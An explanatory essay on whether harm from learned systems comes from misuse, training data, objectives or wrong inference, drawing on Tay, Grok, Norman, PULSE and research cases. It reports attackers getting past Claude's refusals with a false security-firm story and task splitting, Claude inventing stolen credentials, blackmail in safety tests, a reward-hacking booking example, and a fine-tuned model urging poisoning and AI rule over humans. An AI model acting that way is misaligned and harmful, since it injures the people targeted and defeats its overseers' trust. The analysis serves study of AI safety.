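# Bad data or bad objectives: what explains harmful behaviour in learned systems

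## How a learned system comes to cause harm, and where the fault can lie

A learned system is a computer program whose behaviour comes mostly from training on examples, or from trial and reward, rather than from rules that a programmer wrote. Chatbots are learned systems, and so is much of the software that steers driverless cars and robots. When one of them does harm, there is usually no faulty line of code, so researchers, companies and accident investigators have had to look for the fault in the people who used the system, the material it learned from, the score it was trained to raise, or the lesson it drew from sound material and a sound score. They often disagree, which matters because a company that blames its users will rewrite its terms of service, while one that blames its training text will start filtering that text.

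The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific review commissioned by governments, reproduces part of a message that one user reported receiving from an early version of a leading chatbot: "I can blackmail you, I can threaten you, I can hack you". The message has several possible explanations. The user may have goaded the chatbot to get something worth posting online. The training text may have included novels and film scripts in which cornered machines make similar threats. Perhaps the people who rated the chatbot's answers during training preferred lively replies to dull ones, which could have favoured threats. Or the text and the ratings may both have been fine, and the chatbot learned too broad a lesson from many examples of firm refusals, so that it stood its ground against anyone who challenged it. The review calls the chatbot misaligned because it produced outputs that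 no one intended, but this is equally true of the last three explanations and so doesn't help to choose between them.

### How training works

*Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2021) uses the example of a program that must pick out the traffic lights in a grid of photographs. The training data are photographs labelled with the right answers. The model is a mathematical function with a great many adjustable numbers, called parameters. The objective is a formula that gives a higher number the more often the model errs. The learning algorithm repeatedly changes the parameters a little, in whichever direction lowers that number. In reinforcement learning (RL), higher scores are better instead. The system acts, a person or a program scores the result, and the algorithm makes high-scoring behaviour more likely.

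In the last stage, deployment, the company puts the finished model behind a chat window or inside a machine, adds filters, tools and written instructions, and lets people use it. The model's parameters normally no longer change, but the instructions and the users' requests still affect what it does.

In pretraining, one stage of its training, a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a very large body of text. If the model gives probability *p* to the token that came next, its loss on that token is −log *p*, which is about 0.7 when *p* is one half and about 4.6 when *p* is one in a hundred. Training lowers the average loss. The formula is the same for a recipe and a blackmail letter, so predicting either one well lowers the loss. What the model learns at this stage therefore depends almost entirely on the text.

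*K2-Horizon* (2026), by the K2 Team at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, documents a current example from end to end. The team pretrained its largest model on 15.1 trillion tokens of web text, code, mathematics, scientific literature and text in many languages. It then trained the model with the same objective on another 1.9 trillion more carefully chosen tokens, including records of AI agents carrying out tasks. Post-training, which turns a text predictor into an assistant or agent, began with separate copies of the model trained by RL in five domains, such as search and tool use. Each copy acted in an RL environment, such as a search engine or a simulated user. A verifier scored the outcome, and training favoured whatever behaviour had succeeded. The team then merged the copies into one model and trained it on demonstrations of good work.

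Other developers put the demonstrations first. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioners' book on RL, follows that order and adds an optional stage of preference tuning, which pushes the model towards answers that score higher with a human judge or a small model trained to predict human taste. The book warns that this shapes taste well but correctness poorly. It also makes a point relevant to blame, which is that reward can only strengthen what the model already does some of the time. One search agent in the book, before it had seen any demonstrations, wrote malformed queries and failed the format check on every attempt, so it earned the same reward whatever it did and training had no successes to reinforce. By the same reasoning, a reward that favours threats will do little damage to a model that never makes any, and menacing training text may do little damage if later rewards discourage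 threats.

The stages also show that data and objectives are not fully separate. Demonstrations are data, even though they are used in post-training. A learned judge is part of the objective, but it is trained on a data set of human ratings. About 10 trillion tokens of the K2 pretraining text are synthetic, so whatever shaped the systems that generated them, including their objectives, can affect the new model through its data.

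### Four places where fault can lie

The fault lies in the *use* when a system that would otherwise work as intended causes harm because of what someone asked it to do. This is called misuse when it is deliberate, as when a hacker has a chatbot write malicious code, or when users of Microsoft's chatbot Tay set out to make it abusive. Careless instructions from the company that deploys the model are also a fault in the use, though not misuse.

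The fault lies in the *training data* when the examples are false, skewed or planted by an attacker, or when they show behaviour that the system should not copy.

The *objective* is at fault when the score rewards conduct that the designers would reject if they saw it. Designers can rarely measure what they want, so they train on a measurable stand-in, called a proxy. In the talk *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment*, Dragan (2024), a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, imagines an assistant that must book a table at a full restaurant. It breaks into the booking system and replaces another diner's name with its user's. The user sees a reservation and gives a thumbs up, which rewards the break-in. Researchers call earning a high score this way reward hacking.

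Finally, the fault can lie in the *inference*. A system may learn the wrong goal even when every example and every reward is right, which is called goal misgeneralisation. For example, a game-playing agent learned to run to the usual place of a coin instead of to the coin.

Bad data and bad inference are hard to tell apart. Dragan mentions a robot that never meets lava in training and then finds some on its path. One can say that the robot drew the wrong lesson, or that its data were incomplete. Since no data set covers everything, any failure of inference can also be described as a shortage of data. A workable rule is that the fault is one of inference if the examples and scores the system received were correct and it still learned an unintended goal, even if more examples would have fixed the problem.

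Rudner and Toner describe these gaps another way, using three levels of specification. The *ideal specification* is what the designer wants: a robot should move a mug across a room within a certain time, without breaking the mug or anything else. The *design specification* is what the designer writes down, perhaps a formula that rewards distance from other objects and penalises slowness or a misplaced mug. The *revealed specification* is what the system actually does, which is outward evidence of what it learned. The objective is at fault when the design specification departs from the ideal. If the design is good but the system behaves differently, the fault may lie in the data, the inference or the use, and we can't tell which from behaviour alone.

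Even whether a failure belongs to the first of those gaps can depend on how it is described. Amazon built a tool that rated job applicants from one to five stars, and trained it on the résumés of people the company had hired before. It marked down résumés with phrases like "women's chess club captain". Rudner and Toner class this as a misspecified objective, because the tool used resemblance to past hires as a stand-in for being a strong candidate. Someone who thinks the objective was reasonable can equally say that the hiring record was skewed. Both descriptions fit the facts, and either a better record or a better target might have prevented the result. Rudner and Toner add that a system with a well-specified objective can still do harm, for instance because its designer is malicious.

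### Earlier ways of sorting the causes

The best-known attempt to separate these faults is *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016). The paper covers only accidents, meaning harmful results the designer did not want, and sorts them by "where in the process things went wrong". In the first group, the objective is wrong. A cleaning robot rewarded for seeing no mess may switch off its camera. In the second, the designer can recognise good behaviour but cannot check it often, so the robot has to extrapolate from a few answers about what counts as rubbish. In the third, the objective is correct, but the training data are insufficient or poorly curated, or the model is too simple to learn the task. A robot that learned to clean in an office may then be dangerous on a factory floor.

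"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" defines a wrong objective as one that leads to harm when maximised, "even in the limit of perfect learning and infinite data". This definition is useful as a thought experiment about cause, in which we imagine fixing everything except the objective and ask whether the harm remains. The paper has no separate category for a wrong inference from sound training, which would have to be grouped with poor data.

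Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, objected to dividing all AI risk into misuse and accident. They argued that these categories cover only the last step in a chain of causes, the person who misused the tool or the system that misbehaved. Their example was the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in 2018. Commentators first blamed its vision software, but Zwetsloot and Dafoe wrote that engineers had switched off the emergency brake under pressure to make the car look good. They wanted to add a third, structural perspective that includes incentives and competition.

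Raji and Dobbe (2024), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, compared the 2016 scheme with real cases and reached a similar view. One case was IBM's Watson tool for cancer care, on which a Texas hospital spent $62 million over five years. Privacy law kept the developers from using patient records, so they relied on official guidelines and journal articles. When a new drug changed lung cancer treatment on evidence that included only four lung-cancer patients, the system could not adapt to so few cases. An engineer would call that a data problem, and Raji and Dobbe argue that people, rules and working practices decide what data a system gets and whether anyone checks the result. This is a fair criticism of any list that covers only the machine, but the hospital's engineers would still have needed to answer the technical question of whether better records would have fixed the tool.

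A more recent scheme, from Google DeepMind, has a different purpose and groups risks by the defences they call for. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) name four areas of risk. In misuse, the user instructs the system to do harm. In misalignment, the system knowingly does harm that its developer did not intend, on a very broad reading of "knowingly". In mistakes, the system does harm without realising it, as when an agent running a power grid burns out a line that needed maintenance. Structural risks arise from interactions among many people, organisations and systems, with no single one at fault. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that the areas overlap and do not cover every risk. The scheme suits a company planning its defences, but it is less useful for explaining harm after the event, because a model spoiled by poisoned text and a model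 spoiled by a careless reward can both be classed as misalignment.

### The test of cause

A better way to settle blame is to change one factor, hold the rest fixed, and see whether the harm goes away.

In July 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, posted a run of hateful replies. Musk said Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts", as quoted by PolitiFact, which puts much of the blame on users. xAI later said that a software update had restored a set of old instructions, which were live for sixteen hours (Engadget, *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*). To find which of those instructions were responsible, xAI ran "multiple ablations", according to a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced. An ablation removes one component and runs the system again. xAI traced the behaviour to a few lines, including one that read "you are not afraid to offend people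 who are politically correct" and another that told Grok to match the tone of the post it was answering.

This is good evidence that the lines made the difference, but it does not rule out the training as a contributing cause. Another model given the same lines might have been merely rude. Measuring how much the model contributed would require a second experiment that keeps the lines fixed and changes the model.

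Training is harder to test, because someone has to do it again. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) considered three explanations for why Anthropic's model Claude sometimes resorted to blackmail in fictional test scenarios: training meant to make the model well behaved had accidentally encouraged it, the model had generalised badly from other parts of its training, or safety training had left gaps in which the model fell back on habits from pretraining. In one experiment, they added invented stories about well-behaved AIs to the training of a base model and kept the later chat training the same. Misbehaviour fell, and this, along with other results, led them to favour the third explanation. The experiment changes one factor, but that factor is a remedy, and a remedy can work even if its absence didn't cause the problem. To show that particular texts had produced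 the blackmail, one would have to pretrain again without them, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars.

Suppose, though, that a laboratory could afford to train four versions of a chatbot, one for each combination of sound or bad text and sound or bad reward. This table shows, with invented numbers, the share of test conversations in which each version does something harmful.

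| | Sound reward | Bad reward |
|---|---|---|
| **Sound text** | 1% | 5% |
| **Bad text** | 5% | 40% |

In the version with both faults, cleaning up the text alone reduces harm from 40% to 5%, which removes 87.5% of the harm. Repairing the reward alone has the same effect, so the two shares add up to 175%.

The sum is correct. Of the 40%, 1 point occurs anyway, bad text alone adds 4, a bad reward alone adds 4, and the other 31 appear only when both faults are present. Either repair removes those 31 points, so they are counted in the effect of both. If the two faults' effects had simply added up, the last cell would have been 9%, and each repair would have removed 4 of those 9 points, or 44%.

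Epidemiologists have long worked with this arithmetic. *Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology* (Rothman and Greenland, 2005) treats a disease as the product of component causes that are sufficient only in combination, so the strength of any one depends on how common the others are. *On the evolution of concepts* (Pearce and Greenland, 2022) uses the example of smoking and asbestos, where removing either exposure would prevent most of the cases. A Canadian analysis of hospital costs, *Avoidable Portion of Tobacco-Attributable Acute Care Hospital Days and Its Cost*, notes that one case of heart disease may be attributed to smoking, inactivity and poor diet at the same time. It presents this as an advantage, since prevention can start with whichever cause is easiest to address.

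For AI, the same arithmetic means that two careful laboratories can disagree without either being wrong. One adds bad text to a model with a sound reward, sees harm rise by 4 points, and concludes that text matters little. The other adds bad text to a model with a bad reward and sees harm rise by 35 points. The 31-point difference arises only when both text and reward are bad, so no measurement can divide it between them, and splitting it evenly is only a convention.

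The test can also mislead in the opposite direction. If the invented figures were changed so that either fault alone was enough to produce 40%, repairing only the text or only the reward would make no difference, because the remaining fault would still cause the harm. Someone who tried the repairs one at a time would wrongly conclude that neither was at fault. Avoiding this mistake requires testing all four combinations of faulty and repaired text and reward, which few experiments on real systems do.

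Even a full table would not explain the 1% in the cell where text and reward are both sound. The cause could be a user's provocation, or the model generalizing wrongly from good training. To find out which, the laboratory would have to hold the text and the reward fixed and vary the requests, or the situations in which it trains and tests the model.

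## The case for blaming misuse

When a chatbot misbehaves in public, its maker often blames the users first. Microsoft did so in 2016, and so did Musk when Grok posted hateful messages in 2025. This explanation serves the company's interests, but there is also a serious argument for it.

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, argue that looking for safety inside the model is a mistake. They liken a misuse-proof model to "a computer that can't be used for bad things" (quoted in Berkman Klein Center, 2024). The reasoning is clearest for requests that are neither plainly innocent nor plainly criminal. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) calls this the grey zone and places most requests in it. There, the same output can be harmless or harmful depending on who asked for it and why. A list of the weak points in a company's network, for example,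 is useful both to the staff who must repair them and to a thief. Retraining the model won't help if the difference lies outside the conversation. The remedy has to target the person, by checking who is asking, closing accounts or calling the police.

Rescorla (2026) holds a current form of the view, that it is "not practical to prevent model misuse by sophisticated users", but also writes that AI systems can behave badly even when nobody is attacking them. Narayanan and Kapoor think their claim applies less strongly to accidents, and they accept that some kinds of content are a problem whatever the context. A reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, objects to any blanket rule, arguing that some safeguards work best in the model (leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data, for instance) and others in the product around it. *A Conceptual Model to Guide AI Risk Governance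 Strategies* finds many of Narayanan and Kapoor's criticisms compelling but doesn't try to settle the dispute.

If misuse explains a particular harm, the same system should not have caused that harm when used by ordinary people. Microsoft's chatbot Tay is the best-known case for testing this.

### Sixteen hours of Tay

Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot with the persona of an American woman aged 18 to 24, on Twitter, GroupMe and Kik on 23 March 2016. *Microsoft Unveils Sarcastic Millennial Chat Bot Powered By Artificial Intelligence* (Vanian, 2016) reported that day that the company had built Tay from public data and material by staff who included improvisational comedians. Microsoft promised that "the more you chat with Tay the smarter she gets."

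Tay's technology came from XiaoIce, a Microsoft chatbot that by then had 20 million registered users in China, according to *Talking to Bots* (Neff and Nagy, 2016). Both bots stored conversations, searched them for situations like the current one, and ranked the possible replies. Tay also played games, such as repeating a phrase on request or circling a face in a photograph and adding a caption.

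Hostile users soon found both games. In one exchange described in BuzzFeed News' *How The Internet Turned Microsoft's AI Chatbot Into A Neo-Nazi*, a user tried to get Tay to make an antisemitic remark, and Tay answered that it did not comment on such issues. The user then asked it to repeat after him, and it did. Others sent Tay a picture of Hitler to caption. People shared screenshots and methods on the message boards 4chan and 8chan.

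Rivas, Chelsi and colleagues (2020), in *Chatbot Deployment Considerations for Application-Agnostic Human-Machine Dialogues*, list some of Tay's tweets with their times. At 8:32 one evening Tay wrote that "humans are super cool". At 8:59 the next morning it wrote that it was a nice person who just hated everybody, and by 11:45 it was praising Hitler. The first change took more than twelve hours according to their table, although Rivas and colleagues write that it took minutes.

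Microsoft took Tay offline after about sixteen hours and some 96,000 tweets. A week later, its engineers accidentally put the bot back online during a test, and it flooded more than 200,000 feeds with messages saying that people were too fast and should rest, before Microsoft took it offline again.

Microsoft first blamed "a coordinated effort by some users to abuse Tay's commenting skills", in a statement reproduced in NPR's *Microsoft Chatbot Snafu Shows Our Robot Overlords Aren't Ready Yet* (2016). Peter Lee, the head of Microsoft Research, then apologised in *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016). He wrote that his team had built in filters and stress-tested the bot, but that "a coordinated attack by a subset of people exploited a vulnerability in Tay". He also took full responsibility for failing to foresee the attack.

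The Next Web (2016) pointed out that Lee did not say what the vulnerability was. Microsoft had not named the AI techniques it used, and it declined to tell NPR how it had written the algorithm. Outsiders don't know what objective Microsoft trained Tay on, exactly what its filters covered, or whether the repeating game was programmed or learned. They can't even be sure that Tay learned anything from its users during those sixteen hours, although nearly every account assumes it did.

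### Three readings of the same tweets

The evidence for misuse is strong on one point: users supplied most of the worst words. flyingpenguin's *Repeat After Me* (2016), by a security blogger who looked through tens of thousands of Tay's tweets, found that users had almost always dictated the objectionable ones. The blogger drew on work by Russell Thomas, a doctoral student who traced the repeating game to a rule in ALICE, an old open-source library for chatbots. If that is right, nobody taught Tay anything, and it was only repeating what users told it to say. The blogger still blames Microsoft for poor quality control, since someone should have removed the rule before launch.

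The comparison with XiaoIce comes close to testing whether users caused the harmful behaviour. Neff and Nagy describe functionally similar code that was sociable in China and became "a racist sociopath" with American users. This suggests that the users made the difference, but they weren't the only thing that changed. The Chinese networks were also less public, and the bots worked in different languages, so they presumably drew on different recorded conversations.

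On the second reading, the fault lay in the data. Rivas and colleagues write that every new conversation went into Tay's database and that the model trained on it, with no filter for what was fit to learn. Scherer's *Tay the Racist Chatbot* (2016) likewise describes a bot that began by repeating abuse and was soon producing it without being goaded. Microsoft's security staff later helped give this reading official support. The company's *Cyberattacks against machine learning systems are more common than you think* (2020) announced a catalogue of attacks on learned systems, compiled with the research organisation MITRE and others. The catalogue's case studies list Tay as an instance of poisoned training data.

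Smerity, in *TayAndYou*, also blames the data but thinks the harmful material was there before launch. One of Tay's admired witty replies duplicated a tweet from a month earlier, and Smerity expected that many of the other famous ones, clever or vile, were near-copies too. A bot that copied existing tweets could have posted offensive replies without learning anything from its users. MIT Technology Review's *Why Microsoft Accidentally Unleashed a Neo-Nazi Sexbot* (2016) gives an example. A user asked Tay to summarise a Wikipedia entry, and the article's reporter told the user that the bot probably couldn't. Tay answered them both with a remark about rape and Taylor Swift.

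Unprovoked tweets like this are hard to explain by blaming trolls alone, though there may not have been many of them. Tay was posting about a hundred tweets a minute, so if only one in a thousand had been offensive without any prompting, it would still have published 96 such tweets in its short life. Dictation could therefore account for most of the damage, but Tay could still have embarrassed Microsoft without any trolls.

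The third reading is that the objective is to blame. Microsoft promoted Tay as "designed to engage and entertain" (quoted in Fortune, 2016). Neff and Nagy report that XiaoIce's lead developer thought the most important thing about an interaction was the interaction itself. If the training score measures only how closely replies resemble what people say, or how long people keep talking, then an insult can score as well as a kind reply. Zoe Quinn, a game designer whom Tay insulted, made much the same diagnosis in complaining of "content neutral algorithms".

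This reading is plausible but has the least evidence. A company may train a product on a score that differs from what it wants the product to do, and Microsoft has never published the score it used for Tay. Tay's design also took some account of content. It had filters for vulgarity and rules for a few sensitive topics, and it rejected that first antisemitic prompt. The filters and rules look more like patches on the output than part of what Tay had learned, but that is a guess from outside.

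The three readings are compatible but call for different repairs: deleting the repeating rule, cleaning the stored conversations, or changing what counts as a good reply. Deleting the rule would have been by far the easiest and, based on flyingpenguin's evidence, would have removed most of the harm.

### Photoshop or an author's work

Within days, people in the field were arguing about whether any of this was Microsoft's fault. Alex Champandard, an AI developer, thought blaming the makers of bots would halt progress in creative AI. "You don't blame Photoshop for what users make!" he wrote on Twitter.

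The AI researcher Joanna Bryson replied in *Bot authoring is not tool building* that he had confused a tool for making things with a thing somebody had made. Photoshop is a tool, whereas Tay was a finished work, like a picture made with Photoshop, and Microsoft was its author. If Microsoft had instead sold a kit for building bots, and 4% of customers had built abusive ones, she argued, we might condemn those customers while still discussing whether to regulate the kit. But Tay was a single bot that Microsoft had made and had invited the public to talk to. She added that taking responsibility does not meaningfully limit creativity, and that doing so for Twitter bots was already within the state of the art. She praised Microsoft for owning up.

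Bryson has the stronger argument, at least about Tay. Tay published its own tweets from an account that Microsoft ran, whereas a person who makes a hateful image in Photoshop has to publish it themselves. But her argument is about who is accountable for the harm, so one can accept it and still think that the trolls caused the harm. The contrast with Photoshop is also less clear for current systems. A model that a programmer directs from a private terminal is closer to Photoshop than Tay was, even though its developer has shaped how it responds.

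Scherer, writing about the law, saw some merit in treating designers leniently. Nobody can program in all the rules of politeness, which vary between cultures and change over time, and a system prevented from learning bad things may also fail to learn good ones. Warnings would not have stopped the trolls. But he also noted that a system may learn bad behaviour from thousands of people who each contributed very little, some of whom may not know it is learning from them. He expected developers to end up with some legal duty to guard their systems against corruption.

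### A spying campaign

Tay is a weak example for the misuse view because the attack took so little skill. Anthropic made a much better example public in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025).

In mid-September of that year the company noticed suspicious activity on Claude Code, its tool for programmers. It concluded with high confidence that a group sponsored by the Chinese state was using the tool to try to break into the networks of about thirty organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The group succeeded in a small number of cases. People chose the targets. Claude then did 80 to 90% of the work, and its operators stepped in at perhaps four to six decision points in each campaign. Claude sometimes claimed to have stolen credentials that it had made up.

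Anthropic had trained Claude to refuse such work, so the attackers lied to it, saying it was working for a legitimate security firm on a defensive test. They also split the job into small tasks that looked innocent on their own. Over ten days Anthropic banned the accounts as it found them, warned the victims and brought in the authorities. It also expanded its detection systems. In its full report, Anthropic treats the affair as misuse.

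Misuse seems the right label. Identifiable people had a hostile purpose, the model mostly did what they asked competently, and real security testers make very similar requests every day. A version of Claude that refused all such requests would also have refused the defenders, which is the reason Anthropic gives for continuing to release such models. The attackers' pattern of activity exposed them, and that pattern is easier to see from outside any single conversation. Narayanan and Kapoor would expect all of this.

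The model's training still mattered. The attackers had to invent a cover story to hide their purpose, which they would not have needed with a model that helped anybody with anything. The public details of the case come from Anthropic, which has a stake in how people judge its safeguards.

### Instructions from the operator

The Grok affair shows that harmful behaviour can come from the instructions of an operator, the company that runs a model as a product, rather than from the user or the training. These written instructions apply to every conversation, and the operator can change them overnight.

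Musk had pointed to users' prompts, but xAI later put less of the blame on users in a statement quoted by Engadget. The update that restored Grok's old instructions went live at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July 2025. The next day Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler", sometimes without being prompted to. Besides the lines about political correctness and matching a post's tone, xAI singled out one that told Grok to reply like a human and "keep it engaging". According to the company, the three lines led Grok to set aside its "core values" for the sake of an engaging answer and to go along with whatever was already in the thread, including hate speech.

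The users contributed by posting the hate speech that Grok matched. But they were not misusing Grok by posting in a thread where it might reply. Its operator, xAI, had instructed it to take its tone from them. xAI then removed those instructions, reworked the system and published the new instructions.

The old lines may not fully explain Grok's behaviour. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, reported that xAI had already changed Grok's public instructions over the 4 July weekend, telling it not to "shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". She thought that Grok's training and the material it gathers had probably contributed as well. Microsoft, too, wanted Tay to be engaging and talk like the people around it, but nobody knows whether that wish ever became a training score. xAI expressed its wish in an English sentence, so it was at least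 possible to delete the sentence and see what changed.

### When provocation is no excuse

Almost any system will misbehave if somebody tries hard enough, so the fact that a user provoked the harm does little to show whether the user or the system is to blame. After Tay, Sinders, a critic whom Neff and Nagy quote, took the extreme view that if people can teach a bot to be racist, "that's a design flaw". By that standard, almost no failure counts as misuse. At the other extreme, if any provocation counted as misuse, a company could excuse any failure by finding one unpleasant user.

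Miller, Wolf and Grodzinsky (2017), in *Why We Should Have Seen That Coming*, suggest a middle position, although their own is close to Sinders's. They argue that software which goes on learning from the public always has this kind of vulnerability, that a developer who cannot predict what it will do should expect to be surprised, and that "ignorance of a program's future behavior is no excuse". They would require a controlled environment for early learning, outside review of the kind universities apply to experiments on people, openness about what the developer doesn't know, and more testing before release.

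Taken literally, this criterion makes every failure foreseeable, because a developer can always foresee that some kind of surprise will occur. A more usable criterion is based on particular kinds of use. Harm counts as misuse if the system behaves acceptably in the uses, friendly or hostile, that its developer could reasonably have expected where it was released, and if the person who caused the harm had to get past reasonable safeguards to do it. If expected use is enough to produce the harm, the system was unsound when it was released, however badly its users behaved.

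Misuse does not excuse the failure of Microsoft's chatbot Tay, because the abuse was foreseeable. A 2001 study cited by Neff and Nagy had already found that people tend to be rude and domineering towards chatbots, and in 2015 Twitter's chief executive had admitted that the company was bad at dealing with trolls. According to NPR, a list of words not to repeat was a common precaution. In the LessWrong discussion *What can we learn from Microsoft's Tay*, one participant doubted that Microsoft could have tested Tay against users like those on 4chan, but others answered that it could have asked its own employees to abuse the chatbot as badly as they could.

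Miller and colleagues also wanted people to check the tweets during the first day, before the public saw them. Someone who needs three seconds per tweet can read twenty a minute, so five people could have kept up with a hundred tweets a minute. Microsoft could surely have provided five people.

The misuse explanation fails even more clearly for Grok. Grok's ordinary use included replying in X threads that contained offensive posts, and some of its worst replies were unprovoked.

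The spying campaign is harder to judge. Anthropic certainly foresaw that hackers would try to use Claude, so foresight alone doesn't separate this case from Tay. The cases differ on the second half of the criterion, because the attackers had to deceive a model that would have refused an honest request. One could object that posing as a security tester is about the first lie a hacker would think of, and that reasonable safeguards should have been designed to handle it. Based on what Anthropic has published, the campaign still looks like misuse, though how good the safeguards were is a fair question. The same question arises with robots that people talk into doing something dangerous.

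Hindsight can also distort judgments about what was foreseeable, and the standard for what is reasonable changes as defences improve. The repeating game looks absurd now, but the people who left it in presumably thought it was harmless. It therefore helps to write down, before release, which hostile uses a system must withstand.

The criterion shows only when blaming the users is not enough. Unlike the test of cause, it can't identify the fault in the system. Finding Tay's fault by experiment, as xAI tried to do with Grok, would require Tay's stored conversations and training objective, and Microsoft has published neither.

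## The case for blaming the training data

Several people who studied Tay's tweets blamed the material it had learned from. The argument for suspecting the training data first in any system that learns by imitation is simple. If training pushes a system only to match its examples, its behaviour comes from those examples, and the same algorithm will be harmless or harmful depending on its training data.

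The argument can be made exact for a text predictor. Suppose that after certain opening words a share *q* of the continuations in the training text are hostile, and that the model gives hostile continuations a probability *p*. Its average loss is −*q* log *p* − (1 − *q*) log(1 − *p*), which is smallest when *p* equals *q*. If three continuations in a hundred are hostile, the best possible predictor produces hostile continuations three times in a hundred, and one that produced them less often would have a higher loss.

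The share depends on the opening words, which matters for chatbots because a chat assistant is a character whose lines the model predicts. The developer sets up a script in which a user speaks and an assistant answers, and the model fills in the assistant's part from what its training text implies about such a character. Text *about* an AI can therefore change how the AI behaves. Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem* describes a model that researchers fine-tuned, or briefly trained further, on lines such as "The Pangolin chatbot answers in German" and "Latent AI makes Pangolin". These lines described how Pangolin talks and were not samples of its replies, but when a prompt told the model that it was Latent's AI, it answered in German.

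Work on real web text mostly supports the argument. In *RealToxicityPrompts*, Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) found toxic passages in the kind of text that language models learn from, and thought these probably explained why models could turn abusive without provocation. In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) filtered such passages out before pretraining. Their models produced less toxic text but were worse at recognising it. A separate filter for low-quality writing made toxic output more common, which one would not expect from the simple argument.

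### Norman

The plainest demonstration is Norman, a program that writes captions for pictures. Pinar Yanardag, Manuel Cebrian and Iyad Rahwan of MIT named it after the killer in *Psycho*, as Kessler (2018) reported in *MIT Scientists Create 'Psychopath' AI Named Norman*. According to MIT Media Lab's *Norman*, the team trained it on captions from a Reddit forum that documents people's deaths, then showed inkblots to Norman and to a standard captioning program trained on an ordinary collection of pictures. In one pair of results, given in The Lowdown Blog's *MIT Scientists Create Psychopath Artificial Intelligence By Having It Read Reddit Captions* (2018), the standard program produced "A black and white photo of a small bird" and Norman produced "Man gets pulled into dough machine". The team concluded that when people call an algorithm biased, "the culprit is often not the algorithm itself".

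Norman comes close to meeting the test of cause, since the team changed the data and the output changed with it. But the result could hardly have been different, because a captioner trained only on captions about death has nothing else to draw on. One trained only on captions about wedding cakes would presumably describe the inkblots as wedding cakes. An inkblot also has no correct caption, so there is no error to measure. Some press reports, including Kessler's, said Norman was shown gruesome images, but its makers said they had used only the captions, for ethical and technical reasons.

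The bigger gap is between Norman and any system people use. A commercial model learns from a mixture of data that contains only a little disturbing material, and its developer then trains it further to behave well. Norman shows that data can determine behaviour when a model learns from only one kind of data and gets no further training.

### The dispute over PULSE

Researchers disagreed over a less artificial case in June 2020. PULSE, by Sachit Menon and colleagues, turns a pixelated picture of a face into a sharp one. Somebody gave it a pixelated picture of Barack Obama and got back a picture of a white man. Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, wrote on Twitter that "ML systems are biased when data is biased", according to a report in the AI Incident Database. He added that the same system, trained on a data set from Senegal, would make everyone look African. Timnit Gebru, who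 co-led Google's ethical AI team, replied that she was sick of this framing. "You can't just reduce harms caused by ML to dataset bias," she wrote in a tweet reproduced in another report in the database.

LeCun replied that he had never said data was the only source of bias, and that in this case "the bias clearly comes from the data". Kurenkov (*Lessons from the PULSE Model and Discussion*, The Gradient, 2020) reconstructed the exchange and found Gebru's reading of the first tweet perfectly reasonable. Much of the quarrel was about tone and who was lecturing whom.

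On the technical question, there is evidence for both sides. *Image Resolution in Black and White* reports that PULSE's creators trained it on a more diverse data set and that its accuracy with respect to race then ranged from 79% to 90%. That supports LeCun, though it is hard to say how strongly without a matching figure for the original. But PULSE works by searching the faces that another program, StyleGAN, can generate for one that shrinks to the same pixels as the input, and many different faces fit. The artist Mario Klingemann got more varied faces for the Obama picture with slightly different components. He concluded that StyleGAN "is perfectly capable of producing diverse faces" and blamed the search.

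Hooker (2021), in *Moving Beyond "Algorithmic Bias Is a Data Problem"*, makes the general case against LeCun's position, attacking the "surprisingly sticky belief" that a model merely reflects the bias in its data. She points out that choices such as how long to train, or whether to use differential privacy, can change how accurate the model is for under-represented groups while the data stay the same. Differential privacy limits how much any one person's record can influence the model, which reduces accuracy most for groups with few records. Hooker also doubts that cleaning the data is usually practical. As *Bias in the Machine?* summarises her argument, the designer would have to know in advance which sensitive attributes lead to harm and then label them completely.

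One of the Reddit comments Kurenkov collected shows how data and design combine. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a group makes up 4% of a data set, and that a model is right 60% of the time for that group and 95% of the time for everyone else. Raising the small group's accuracy to 95% would raise average accuracy by 1.4 points. A 1.5-point improvement for everyone else would raise it slightly more. Training that maximises the average therefore gains little from fixing the small group's much lower accuracy. The designer could help by collecting more examples of the small group or by giving its errors more weight.

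Hooker's argument still leaves the data partly to blame, because the imbalance determines which group is at risk. Design then determines how much of that risk turns into errors. LeCun may well have been right to blame the data for PULSE's behaviour, but biased data is a poor excuse for a designer who could have corrected for it and didn't.

### Insecure code

Norman and PULSE both produced output that resembled their training data. In 2025 Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues produced a model that behaved far worse than anything in the data they had added.

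Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025) describes how researchers fine-tuned several large models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, on 6,000 examples of a user asking for something simple, such as a function that copies a file. In each example, the assistant supplied code with a security hole and did not mention it. Nothing in the data labelled the code as bad.

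The resulting model wrote insecure code, as expected. When the team asked it to rate the security of its code out of 100, it gave a 15. They then asked it to rate its own alignment, and it gave a 40, which made them look further. The computer scientist Anna Sztyber-Betley suggested asking for a napalm recipe, and the model refused. But it gave alarming answers to harmless questions. When asked for three philosophical thoughts, it wrote that AIs are superior to humans and should enslave them. It suggested that a user who'd had enough of her husband bake him muffins laced with antifreeze. The team called this emergent misalignment.

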